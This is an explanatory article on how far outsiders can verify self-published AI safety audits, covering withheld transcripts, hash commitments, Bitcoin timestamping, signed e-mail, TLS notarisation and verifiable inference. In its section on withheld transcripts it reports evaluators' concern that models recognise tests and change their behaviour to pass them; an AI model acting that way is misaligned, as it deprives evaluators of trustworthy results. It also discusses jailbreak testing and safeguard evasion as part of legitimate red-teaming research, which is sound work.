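# How far outsiders can verify self-published AI safety audits that rest on unreleased transcripts and cryptographic timestamps

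## What does a self-published AI safety audit ask its readers to believe?

A behavioural audit tests how a language model acts in chosen situations. A tester sets up a conversation, records the model's replies and judges whether they show some behaviour of interest, such as lying, helping with a crime or encouraging a user to hurt themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes testing in much the same way, with some tests measuring what a system can do and others looking for problematic behaviour. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside specialist organisations also run them, often under an agreement with the developer.

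A self-published AI safety audit is a report on a model's behaviour that a person or group publishes without prior outside review, and usually without the developer's help. Anyone with an account can carry one out. The audits considered here quote conversations that readers cannot see in full. Some come with a hash, a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. Some authors also anchor the hash by placing it in a public record, such as a blockchain, to show that the file existed by a certain time. Whether these measures give an outsider reason to believe an audit depends on which part of the audit is in question.

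### How a tester produces a result

The tester starts with a scenario, the fixed set-up and prompts that the model will go through. The set-up includes a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's first message. It may tell the model to act as a bank's help desk or to play a cruel character in a story, and it can change the replies a great deal. The tester can write all the user messages in advance, so that they are the same in every conversation, even where they no longer fit the model's last reply. Having a person or a second model improvise them makes the conversations more natural but harder to compare.

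Each execution of a scenario is called a run. It produces a transcript, the full record of the exchange, including the system prompt, user turns, replies and any tool calls (requests by the model to use a program such as a web search). Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same scenario can end in refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Testers therefore do several runs and report a rate. A scorer, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether each transcript shows the behaviour. A result such as "30% of runs" is the number of transcripts the scorer marked as showing the behaviour, divided by the number scored. Changing the scenario or the scoring rule can change this rate.

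An audit's findings also depend on how the tester reached the model. Through a developer interface, or API, the tester's own program sends text to the model. The tester normally writes the system prompt and can often choose a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model. In a consumer app, the company supplies the system prompt, may add filters and details from earlier chats, and can change the model behind the product name without telling anyone. An app test is closer to what the public uses, though an API test is easier to describe exactly. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that when a closed system gives no answer, the tester often cannot tell whether a moderation filter caught the question, the model declined or the user interface cut the answer off. A finding from an app test therefore applies to the model combined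 with the company's prompt, filters and interface, and an API result may not hold for the app.

### Who publishes, and where

University researchers, small non-profits, security specialists and hobbyists all publish tests of this kind. Longpre and colleagues mention an artist whose tests of Midjourney, an image generator, pointed to a "visual plagiarism problem". Reports appear in archives that post papers before peer review, on forums where readers can criticize them in the comments, and on authors' own websites, where they can be revised or removed by the author.

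These authors have no common standard for what to include. Professional evaluators who spoke to NPR said that they have no standards for what their reports include or leave out either. Developers' own disclosures are also limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Companies often gave too little detail about their own evaluations for outsiders to reproduce them. Independent authors who keep transcripts private are doing what much richer organizations do, but that is not a reason to believe them.

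### Why authors hold transcripts back

Auditors have decent reasons to withhold transcripts. Publishing a transcript in which a model explains how to do something dangerous would spread the instructions. Publishing a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards would let other people use it until the developer fixes the weakness. Longpre and colleagues propose rules under which good-faith testers keep the details of a vulnerability confidential if releasing them would break the law, or until an agreed period has passed after reporting it, usually 90 days.

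Privacy is another reason to withhold transcripts. A transcript may contain personal details about the tester or about a real user who shared a conversation. The same proposed rules are stricter when a test exposes other people's data: the tester should stop, report it at once and delete all copies. Following them leaves a gap in the record, and readers cannot tell whether the tester deleted the material to protect privacy or left it out because it was inconvenient.

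Test prompts also become less useful once they are public, because they can end up in the training data for later models. A model trained on them may do well on the test without having changed elsewhere. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so an outsider has little chance of learning whether a model was trained on a published prompt. Evaluators also worry, according to NPR, that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. Publishing the scenarios would presumably make the tests easier to recognise.

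The last reason is legal risk. In 2024 the leading companies' terms of service prohibited tests for most of the sensitive flaws, and a full transcript is evidence of the breach and may help identify the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They also heard in informal discussions with colleagues that uncertainty led some researchers to share findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce. They acknowledge that this sample was skewed because it left out everyone the risk had already deterred.

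Each of these reasons justifies withholding some part of a transcript from some readers. Dangerous instructions justify cutting the passages that contain them. A scenario can be kept from the public if publishing its prompts would make them less useful for testing, but a trusted reviewer could still read it in confidence. None of the four reasons seems to justify withholding the number of runs or the name of the model snapshot. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (2026), a self-published guide to judging developers' safety documents, gives little or no credit for unreported material. It allows partial credit for a redaction if the document explains what is missing and why, and leaves enough structure for readers to assess the claim. The rule is sensible and would work well for audits of behaviour too.

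### The safe-harbour proposal and what came of it

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues set out to fix the legal problem by asking developers for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith testers under two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (unauthorised access to computers) and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (getting round technical locks on copyrighted works). It would also waive any terms of service that forbade the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise research accounts, open an access programme with independent review and let testers appeal against suspensions. In return, testers would follow the company's disclosure policy. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, and the scheme did not cover criminal liability.

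The results so far are patchy. OpenAI read an early draft and widened its existing policy to cover "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Librarian of Congress refused AI researchers an exemption from Section 1201 of American copyright law. The Copyright Office did state that several common techniques, including jailbreak prompts and opening a new account after a ban, do not on their own breach that section. The Center, which advocates such protection, concedes that testers still lack a clear safe harbour and that other anti-hacking laws may apply to them.

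In January 2026 HackerOne, a company through which firms invite outsiders to report security flaws, launched a safe harbour for AI research. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that firms adopting it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. It is optional and covers only AI systems that the adopting firm owns or controls. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide says the safe harbour does not widen the list of systems a firm has opened to testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside testing more tightly, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI picks the members of its testing network by application. Anthropic restricts what researchers may disclose about a vulnerability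 before it gives notice, and describes this as coordination over timing.

People who test on their own still risk having their accounts closed. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese news article, warns users of the three chat services that trying to get round safeguards can cause trouble and that they should not assume the services accept research. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have outside evaluators register with the Department of Commerce and review developers regularly. This would probably help established evaluators more than it would help a lone tester with a consumer account.

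### The seven claims

An author who publishes an audit asks readers to accept seven separate things.

| Claim | What the author asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The record existed by the stated date. | The author created the file, or part of it, later. |
| Integrity | The record has not changed since. | Someone altered, added or removed anything after that date. |
| Origin | The record came from the named model in the stated conditions. | Another model or a person wrote the replies, or the system prompt or settings differed from those in the report. |
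| Completeness | The author left out nothing relevant. | The author omitted runs that would change the result, or cut turns that change the meaning of a quoted reply. |
| Scoring | The scorer judged the behaviour correctly. | The scorer counted replies that do not show the behaviour, or missed replies that do. |
| Frequency | The behaviour occurs at the stated rate. | Over many runs in the same conditions, the model shows it clearly more or less often. |
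| Interpretation | The results support the report's conclusion. | The conclusion reaches beyond what the tested scenarios can show. |

Proof of one claim does not carry over to the next. A conversation that somebody typed by hand can have an impeccable date.

### One invented report, claim by claim

In a hypothetical report, the author writes that a named model encouraged self-harm in 7 of 10 conversations, and publishes one hash and two excerpts. People would have good reason to pay attention. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm.

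How far readers can trust the date depends on where the hash was published. If it appears only on the author's own page, it is only as trustworthy as that page's date. If the author anchored it with a cryptographic timestamp, outsiders can at least date the hash. They cannot yet check the file's integrity, because only the author has the file needed to recompute the hash. Readers also do not know whether the hash covers all ten transcripts or just the two excerpts.

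The excerpts' only evidence of origin is a model's name beside the text. Even if the replies are genuine, the audit's claim could be false, for instance if an undisclosed system prompt told the model to play a character who urges people on.

Missing material alone could invalidate the headline finding. If the author held fifty conversations and reported the ten most alarming, and the other forty were harmless, the true count is 7 of 50, or 14%. Cuts within a conversation can also mislead, because the model may have given a crisis line's number two turns after an excerpt ends.

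Readers also have to trust the scoring. "Encouraged" could mean that the model urged the user to act, or only that it sympathised and failed to object. An outsider can judge two excerpts. If both look bad and are genuine and fairly cut, they support 2 cases out of 10. The other five reported cases of encouragement rest on the author's word.

Even if all of that holds up, ten runs are very few. If the runs were independent, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93% (the standard exact 95% interval). The meaning of the result also depends on whether the author ran one scenario ten times, which measures how the model handles a single situation, or ten scenarios once each, which samples a range of situations.

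Finally, readers must accept the report's interpretation. Ten API conversations written to provoke a bad reply do not establish, for example, that the model is unsafe for teenagers. A Redwood Research researcher told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. A consumer app with its own filters is a different setting from the API.

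### "Not verifiable" and "false"

The public evidence for the invented report, one hash and two excerpts, would look the same if its author had made the conversations up. The report is therefore "not verifiable", but it may still be right, and its author may have kept perfect records and scored them fairly. Calling a claim false requires evidence against it, such as proof that the named snapshot did not yet exist on the date of the supposed conversations.

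A claim's status can also change. Once the author releases the file, readers can check its integrity against the earlier hash. A reviewer who reads the ten transcripts in confidence may be able to settle the scoring, though everyone else still cannot. The *Safety-Claim Audit Framework* separates a document's quality from confidence in its evidence, and labels claims "low" if they depend mainly on redacted or unspecified material. The 7-of-10 report would get that label, but a researcher could still reasonably take it as a lead and test the model.

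## What does a hash or blockchain timestamp prove about a transcript?

A hash can support two of the seven claims, date and integrity, but it can support integrity only after the author releases the hashed file. In the invented 7-of-10 report, the author published a hash but withheld the file. How much releasing the file would help depends on how the author made the hash, where they put it, and what they could have known at the time.

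### What a hash does

The usual choice is SHA-256, a function specified by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It takes a file of practically any size and returns 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f, each standing for four bits). For a file that contains "Hello World!" and a line break, the value is:

`03ba204e50d126e4674c005e04d82e84c21366780af1f43bd54a37816b6ab340`

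Anyone who runs SHA-256 on the same file gets the same hash. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), any change to the file will, with very high probability, change the hash. Finding a file that matches a given hash, or two different files that share one, is also computationally infeasible.

Finding a file that matches a given 256-bit hash by trial and error takes around 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77. Finding any two files that share a hash takes only about 2^128, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. That is still far out of reach, but it is the more relevant figure if the author might be cheating. An author who could make two files with the same hash, one containing a harmless transcript and the other an alarming one, could publish the hash and decide later which file to show.

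Nobody knows how to create two messages with the same SHA-256 hash. Today's computers can do this with SHA-1, an older function, as SecurityWeek reports. NIST dates the first serious attack of this kind on SHA-1 to 2005 and plans to complete the move away from SHA-1 by the end of 2030. A SHA-1 hash has 40 digits, so readers can spot a likely one by counting.

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file. If someone copies a conversation from a web page into a document, or saves it with different line endings, the new file has a different hash even though every word is the same. The author therefore has to keep the original file unchanged. If the author hashed a compressed archive, they have to keep that archive too, because compressing the same transcripts again can produce different bytes.

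### Why short texts need a salt

A hash does not hide a text that people can guess. Suppose an author wants to commit to the scorer's verdicts on ten transcripts before showing them to anyone, and publishes the hash of a file with ten lines that each read "yes" or "no". Only 2^10, or 1,024, such files are possible, so a reader can hash them all in less than a second and see which one matches. If an author publishes a transcript with the user's name blacked out, along with the hash of the full version, a reader can also try likely names in the gap until the hash matches.

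The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the author keeps secret. The author publishes H(salt, text), the hash of the salt followed directly by the text. With a random 128-bit salt, someone testing a guess would have to try up to 2^128 salts for each candidate text. To open the commitment, the author releases the salt and the text so that anyone can recompute the hash. Until then the text stays hidden, and the author cannot swap in a different one.

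The salt needs a fixed length that the author announces in advance. Otherwise, a salt ending in "un" followed by the text "safe" would be the same string as a shorter salt followed by "unsafe", and the author could later claim to have committed to either text.

### One hash for many transcripts

An author with a hundred transcripts could pack them into one archive and publish its hash, but then nobody could check a single transcript without receiving all of them. A Merkle tree solves this problem. For four transcripts, T1 to T4, the author first hashes each one with its own salt, then hashes the results in pairs (the sign || means "joined end to end"):

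```
h1 = H(salt1, T1)     h2 = H(salt2, T2)
h3 = H(salt3, T3)     h4 = H(salt4, T4)

h12 = H(h1 || h2)     h34 = H(h3 || h4)

root = H(h12 || h34)
```

The author publishes only the root. To show later that the third transcript belongs to the set, they release T3, salt3, h4 and h12. A reader then does the following:

1. Compute h3 from salt3 and T3.
2. Join h3 and h4, in that order, and hash them to get h34.
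3. Join h12 and h34 and hash them.
4. Compare the result with the published root.

If the two values match, T3 was in the set when the author fixed the root. An altered T3 would give a different h3 and therefore a different root. The reader learns nothing about the text of the other three transcripts, because the salts prevent anyone from testing guesses against h4 or h12.

The proof needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, so it takes only 14 hashes for 10,000 transcripts. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes timestamping 750 million files. A single balanced tree of that size would need about 30 hashes per file, which is less than a kilobyte. The root alone does not show how many transcripts are under it, so readers cannot use it to check for missing runs.

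### From a file to a Bitcoin block

Anchoring puts the hash somewhere the author cannot edit, unlike a page on their own website. OpenTimestamps, a free tool, uses the blockchain of the digital currency Bitcoin, a public list of transactions copied on computers around the world. The transactions are grouped into blocks, and operators called miners add a block about every ten minutes.

A transcript's hash gets there in five steps:

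1. The author's program computes the SHA-256 hash of the file, adds a random 128-bit value and hashes the result again, as Redaelli (2024), in *Timestamping with OpenTimestamps*, explains. It sends only this second hash to the servers, so they learn nothing about the contents.
2. A server combines all the hashes it received in the same second into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar, a public server that keeps a list of such roots. The author gets an unfinished proof file within about a second.
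3. The calendar combines the waiting roots into another tree and puts the top hash into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A miner includes that transaction in a block. The block's transactions form a Merkle tree of their own, and its root goes into the block header, an 80-byte summary that also contains the time.
5. A few hours later, the author runs an "upgrade" command that fetches the missing hashes from the calendar and completes the proof file.

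A finished proof is a list of simple operations, such as "put these bytes in front" or "hash the result". Todd, the Bitcoin developer who started OpenTimestamps, works through an example in his announcement of the project, using the "Hello World!" file, whose hash went into a Bitcoin transaction. A checker hashes the file, adds the other bytes of the transaction, hashes again, and then joins eleven more hashes one after another. The final value is the Merkle root in the header of block 358,391, dated 28 May 2015. Changing one letter of the file would change the final value, so the file must have existed before the header did.

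The calendars cannot forge a date, because the checker relies on the block header and not on the calendar's claims. At worst, they can go offline. That would hurt an author who had kept only an unfinished proof, so it makes sense to complete the proof and publish it with the report. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* lists four default calendars, all free and without registration. Price used to be more of an obstacle. The writer Gwern noted that one earlier service charged $3.81 per timestamp in 2015.

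The finished proof file contains the plain SHA-256 hash of the original, so anyone who has the proof can test guesses about what the original says. The random value added in the first step hides this hash only from the calendars. An author who stamps something guessable, such as a list of verdicts, should add a salt to the file before stamping it.

### How exact is the date?

Miners set the time in the block header, and Bitcoin's rules don't require it to be exact. Todd estimates that the time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

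*Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, a post on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, considers a bad case in which half the mining power is dishonest. It would then take 5 blocks to reach 97% confidence and 20 blocks, or a little over three hours on average, to reach 99.9999%. These figures match 1 − 0.5^N, the chance that an honest miner made at least one of N blocks. The post also says there is no known case of miners backdating blocks significantly on a wide scale.

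The standard program is more cautious than this and rounds the time to the nearest day, according to *The Restamp Project*, an effort to add more exact time evidence to Bitcoin blocks. That is precise enough for most audits. A few hours make no difference if an author says that a transcript is three weeks older than the developer's fix, but the timestamp cannot show which came first if both date from the same afternoon.

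Old timestamps should also remain verifiable. The program's documentation, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTimestamps client*, claims that even an attacker with most of Bitcoin's mining power could not make past timestamps unverifiable, because so many people have already seen the chain, though a catastrophic failure of the hash functions could. This is the project's own claim, but the reasoning seems sound, since an attacker would have to replace a history already copied by thousands of people.

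### A signed date from an authority

In an older method, the author sends a hash to an organisation called a timestamp authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and returns the signed token. The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, defined this exchange in RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (2001).

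To check a token, a reader first computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the token. According to Criipto, a company that sells digital-identity services, the remaining checks are to validate the authority's signature against its certificate, trace that certificate to a trusted root and make sure that nobody has revoked it. Ordinary software can run all these checks in a moment.

| | OpenTimestamps | RFC 3161 authority |
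|---|---|---|
| Where the time comes from | The header of a Bitcoin block | The authority's clock |
| Precision | Hours (the program shows a day) | Normally a second |
| Wait for a complete proof | A few hours | Seconds |
| Whom the reader trusts | Bitcoin's miners as a group, to date blocks roughly correctly | One organisation, to keep an honest clock and protect its signing key |
| What the reader needs | The file, the proof file and Bitcoin's block headers | The file, the signed token and the authority's certificates |

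The authority's timestamp comes faster and is more exact, but a dishonest authority, or anyone who stole its key, could sign a false date. Who runs the authority also matters. The IETF standard allows an organisation to operate one for its own internal use, and a token from a server that the audit's author controls proves no more than the author's own claim about the date. An author can use both methods on the same file, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

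### What a checker needs

To check an OpenTimestamps proof, an outsider needs the exact file, the completed proof file and the public record. The documentation for the OpenTimestamps program calls for a Bitcoin node, which is a computer running Bitcoin's software with its own copy of the chain. A "pruned" node, which discards old blocks after checking them, is enough. Submitting the proof file to the project's website is much easier, but the reader then relies on the people who run the site to report the result honestly. Setting up a node takes time, but the check is then a single command, and one person can run it and share the result with everyone else.

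If the author withholds the transcript file but publishes the proof file, a reader can start from the hash stored in the proof file and follow the operations up to the block. This dates a string of 64 digits, but the reader cannot tell whether the string came from ten transcripts, an unrelated document, or no file at all. If the author also withholds the proof file, the reader cannot date the string either.

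Readers cannot use the published hash of a full transcript to check an excerpt, because the excerpt's hash has no visible relation to the full transcript's hash. They need the whole file, unless the author set up a scheme such as a Merkle tree beforehand.

If the 7-of-10 report came with the file and a valid proof, readers could confirm that the ten transcripts existed in exactly this form by a certain day. They could also read the two excerpts in context. The hash would still not help verify the other five claims.

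### A latest date, and the harder problem of an earliest one

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but the file can be much older. In June, an author could timestamp a conversation from January and present it as a test of the model available in June. The timestamp would be valid, but readers would be misled about which snapshot the author had tested.

To set an earliest date for a file, an author can include something in it that nobody could have known before then, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block, which is unpredictable until a miner finds the block. A file that contains the hash of a block from 10:00 on 3 June cannot have existed in that form on 2 June. If the author then timestamps the file on the Bitcoin blockchain, it must have been created between that block and the one that records the timestamp, give or take the few hours by which block times can be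 off. The author can also use a number from a random beacon, a public service that issues fresh random numbers at set times, instead of a block hash.

Unlike the latest date, this earliest date mostly does not hold against a dishonest author. It applies to the finished file, and someone can paste a new block hash into an old conversation. Having the tester put the block hash in the first message and ask the model to repeat it makes accidental mix-ups less likely, but someone willing to edit the transcript can add the hash to the reply too.

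The difference matters when an author timestamps a scoring rule to show that they fixed it before seeing any results. A timestamp of 1 May proves that the rule existed by then, but the author could still have done the runs in April. The evidence is much better if the model was not yet available on 1 May, because the runs could not have happened before its release, and the author does not control the release date.

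### Who made the file, and is it true?

A timestamp does not identify a file's author. Anyone with a copy of the file can stamp it, and the calendars don't require a name. But if someone stamps several files with a single command, most of the operations in the proofs are identical, which the OpenTimestamps documentation describes as very strong evidence that the same person stamped them. This links the files to each other but not to a named person. To identify themselves, the author would have to add a digital signature, and readers would need to know whose key made it.

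A timestamp also doesn't prove that the contents are true. Todd gives the example of a colleague who disputes what an old chat log says they said. If the person keeping the log had known at the time that the remark would matter, they could have stamped two conflicting logs and later produced whichever one suited them. An audit's author could likewise stamp two versions of a transcript, one in which the model refuses and one in which it complies, and both proofs would be valid. An author could also stamp many files and reveal only the favourable ones.

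A patient forger can also defeat timestamps. Todd discusses a digital currency whose supporters claimed that its community was two years old. Its creators could have spent those two years timestamping material that the public never saw, so the community could have been fake even though every date was correct.

His other examples are more encouraging. If an archiving service stamped a copy of a website two years before a lawsuit, a forger would have needed to break in before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit. The timestamp does not prove the copy is authentic, but it rules out most of the people who might have wanted to change it. Timestamps can also help after a break-in if the owner knows when the intruder got in, because any record stamped earlier is safe and investigators can concentrate on the rest.

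In these cases the date is useful because nobody had both the motive and the knowledge to fake the record when it was timestamped. But in a behavioural audit, the tester usually knows from the start what an alarming transcript would look like, so an early date is poor evidence against fabrication. It can still settle narrower disputes, such as whether the author changed a transcript after critics complained, or whether the record is older than a developer's fix.

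### The Core Lightning prediction

Anchoring is more valuable when the file contains something its author should not have been able to know yet. An attempt of this kind in August 2026 concerned Core Lightning, software for running nodes on the Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin.

The Core Lightning project had been receiving security reports since early August. As of 26 August, it had published neither a repaired version nor an advisory, according to The Defiant's *Core Lightning Tells Node Operators to Go Offline With No Patch Published*. Early the next day, Blockstream (2026), a company that develops the software, said that several of the many AI-generated reports were real and told operators to restart their nodes in offline mode. The repaired program then came out without its source code. Blockstream's *Update Now* (2026) explains that a patch shows which code it changes,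 so attackers could have worked out the flaws before operators had upgraded. The company scheduled the source release for 11 September, 14 days after the program.

*Three AI models audited Core Lightning before the CVEs dropped* (2026) calls itself a "sealed prediction" and is dated 27 August. CVEs are public catalogue entries for security flaws. Its authors had three AI models look for vulnerabilities in a specific version of Core Lightning. They published the hash of an archive and the document's opening lines, and kept the findings private. Once the advisories came out, they planned to compare them with the findings to count how many real flaws the models had found and how many false ones they had reported.

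The design is good because other people decide what the advisories contain, so the authors cannot change them to match the archive. The public had no list of the flaws to copy from on 27 August. If the archive names a specific flaw that became public months later, and the archive's date is correct, somebody knew about the flaw before it was public. Ordinary transcripts of a chatbot behaving badly have no comparable later event to check them against.

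The execution is less careful. The published hash has 40 digits, the length of a SHA-1 value, so in principle someone could have prepared two archives that share it. There is no sign that anyone did, and SHA-256, which is just as easy to use, would have removed the doubt. The OpenTimestamps program uses SHA-256 by default, so a proof made directly from the archive would also remove it. But the post contains no proof file, only a note that the timestamp "is being mined". Until the authors release a completed proof, the post itself is the only evidence for the date. Readers also cannot confirm that the archive contains the quoted document.

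A Bitcoin timestamp from 27 August has a margin of several hours, so it might not clearly predate the repaired program, which came out on 28 August. Once that program was out, a skilled person could have started comparing it with the old version to find the changes. The timestamp would still come well before the detailed advisories and the planned release of the source code on 11 September.

Nobody appears to have published the archive or the promised comparison under the document's title or file name by 4 December 2026. Some of the answers are available, though. Coin Insider's *Core Lightning Disclosure Details Patched Node Crash Vulnerability* describes an advisory of 13 November about two ways to crash a node by reusing a payment-channel identifier. The developers fixed the first, which involved reconnecting to the node, in version 26.06.6 in July, and the second, which involved closed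 channels, in version 26.06.8 in September.

The three models examined the code as it stood one change after version 26.06.6. The second flaw was probably still there, so naming it would count as a success. The first flaw should already have been gone, so a model that reported it as a current problem would be mistaken. Version 26.06.10, released on 4 November, fixed further flaws that could also go into the comparison.

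Even when a finding matches a published flaw, an early timestamp shows only that the finding came before publication. The models may not have made it independently, because the people who reported the flaw and the developers who confirmed it knew the details before the public did. A match is also weaker evidence when the archive lists many suspected flaws. If it lists 5 and 3 turn out to be real, that is impressive, but if it lists 300, a few matches could be luck. The number of invented flaws would also remain uncertain for some time, because a finding that matches no advisory might be an error or a real flaw that nobody has disclosed yet.

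## How can an outsider tell that a transcript came from the named model?

A valid timestamp on the 7-of-10 report would not show that a model wrote any of the conversations in it, because the author could have invented or edited them before computing the hash.

A genuine reply can also mislead if an undisclosed system prompt or earlier turns steered the model towards it. In a consumer app, the service may also have added stored memory (notes from the user's previous chats). An excerpt shows none of this, so good evidence of origin has to cover the model's full input as well as its output.

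The provider is another possible source of error, because the tester doesn't know which model answered. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as sending requests to a smaller model under load or using a cheaper system prompt. Most research on proving a reply's origin focuses on cheating by the provider. Readers of a self-published audit have more reason to worry about cheating by its author, since a provider gains little by faking replies that make its own model look bad. Some of the most expensive methods therefore guard against the less likely kind of cheating.

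*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits among the problems that still need technical work. For now, auditors can offer several kinds of evidence of a transcript's origin, ranging from nearly worthless to very strong.

### Screenshots, exports and share links

Screenshots are the weakest evidence. Anyone can use a browser's built-in developer tools to change the text of a web page and then take a screenshot, without any skill in image editing. A screen recording is only slightly harder to fake.

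Many chat services let users export their account history. An export usually holds more detail than a screenshot, such as message times and internal identifiers, and a forger has to keep all of it consistent. But it is normally an unsigned text file, so the author could edit it before sharing it. It would be much stronger evidence if a reviewer downloaded it directly from the author's account, though few people would want to show a stranger all their private chats.

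A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the provider's own website, so the author can't have made up the model's replies unless the service lets users edit them. The copy may leave out the user's custom instructions and stored memory, and it may give a product name instead of a model snapshot. The author can also delete the link later. A share link is still the best free evidence for a test in a consumer app.

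### Request identifiers and signed e-mail

API replies generally come with a request identifier, which only the provider can look up in its logs. If the provider confirms the identifier, that rules out an invented conversation, and the logs may also show the model snapshot and the system prompt. However, the provider can refuse to check, and it may delete its logs after a few weeks. Publishing identifiers has some value even if nobody looks them up, because an author who made them up would risk a public denial.

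A provider's confirmation would probably arrive by e-mail, which is where DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) comes in. It works as follows:

1. The sender's mail server hashes the body of the message. It signs this hash and selected header lines, including the "From" line, with a private key.
2. The sender's domain publishes the matching public key in the internet's domain name system.
3. Anyone with the original message can fetch the public key and check the signature.

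A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts, but a claim in the message about a model can still be false. For example, a support employee who writes that a certain snapshot handled a request might have looked at the wrong log.

It also matters which domain signed the e-mail. If an author e-mails a transcript to themselves from a Gmail account, Google's servers sign it whatever it contains, as they do their users' other outgoing mail. When a chat service e-mails a link to download an account export, its signature covers the link but not the exported file.

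Authors should keep the raw message with all its headers, because a copied or forwarded version usually fails the check. Domains replace their keys from time to time, and some cryptographers recommend publishing the retired private keys to make old mail deniable. Once a domain publishes a key, anyone can forge messages with it. Timestamping the raw message before then shows that it wasn't forged with the published key.

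### Proving what a website sent

Browsers and API programs connect to a provider using an encryption protocol called TLS. The provider's server first proves its identity with a certificate, and then both sides use shared secret keys to encrypt and authenticate their messages. A tester can't use saved traffic to prove to anyone else what the provider sent, because the tester has the same keys and could have forged the provider's messages.

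TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by bringing in a second party, called a notary:

1. The tester and the notary each hold a share of the connection's keys, so that neither can encrypt or authenticate a message alone.
2. They run the connection to the provider together, using a technique that lets two parties compute with their combined secrets without showing them to each other. The notary does not see the conversation, and the provider sees an ordinary connection.
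3. The tester commits to the recorded session before the notary gives up its share of the keys.
4. The notary signs the commitment together with the identity of the server.
5. The tester later reveals all or part of the session, and readers check it against the notary's signature.

In a related design, the notary relays the encrypted traffic and so has its own copy. Either way, the tester can't invent or edit a reply without the notary's help. The notary must therefore be independent, because a tester who controls it can forge any reply.

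The method suits API tests best. The tester's request contains the system prompt, the earlier turns and the requested model snapshot, so a fully revealed session shows all of them. In a consumer app, the company adds its own instructions and stored memory on its servers, and the proof doesn't cover those additions. The tester can hide parts of the session, such as an account password. They could also hide the system prompt, but readers would at least see that something had been removed.

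A web-session proof shows what the provider's server sent, but not which model produced it. It has to run during the conversation, so it can't authenticate old transcripts, and it slows the connection.

### Replies signed by the provider

A provider could instead sign every reply, together with the full input, the snapshot's name and the time. Signing a reply takes far less computing than generating it. The main doubt about the 7-of-10 report is whether its author made the replies up, and signed replies would settle that. Song objects that a signed receipt is only a statement from the party that might be cheating, which is a fair objection if a customer suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper model.

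The large chat services do not routinely sign their replies in a way that outsiders can check. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a business can pay for a premium model and still get no proof from the reply itself that this model wrote it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype for provably "signing" model outputs. Its November 2026 release goes well beyond an ordinary signature.

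### How verifiable inference works

Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into a reply. In verifiable inference, the provider proves that a particular model did this computation:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training has set and that determine how the model responds. This fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The tester sends a prompt, and the provider returns a reply.
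3. The provider translates the computation into a very large set of equations, which all hold only if every step was correct. It then produces a proof that they hold for the committed weights, this prompt and this reply.
4. The checker verifies the proof using the commitment, the prompt and the reply. The proof is built so that random spot checks expose a false computation with overwhelming probability, so the checker needs neither the weights nor the hardware to run the model.

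The third step is hard because models normally compute with rounded decimal numbers (floating-point arithmetic). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the results change with the order of the additions and with the other requests the machine is handling. If this changes one token (a piece of a word that the model reads or writes), everything after it changes too. Many proof systems therefore use a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers, which gives the same answer every time.

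A proof may cover only some parts of the exchange. In a blog post, Kind distinguishes the integrity of the input, the parameters, the model and the output. A proof could establish that the right model wrote a reply without showing whether the provider had added something to the prompt.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 17 billion out of about 400 billion.

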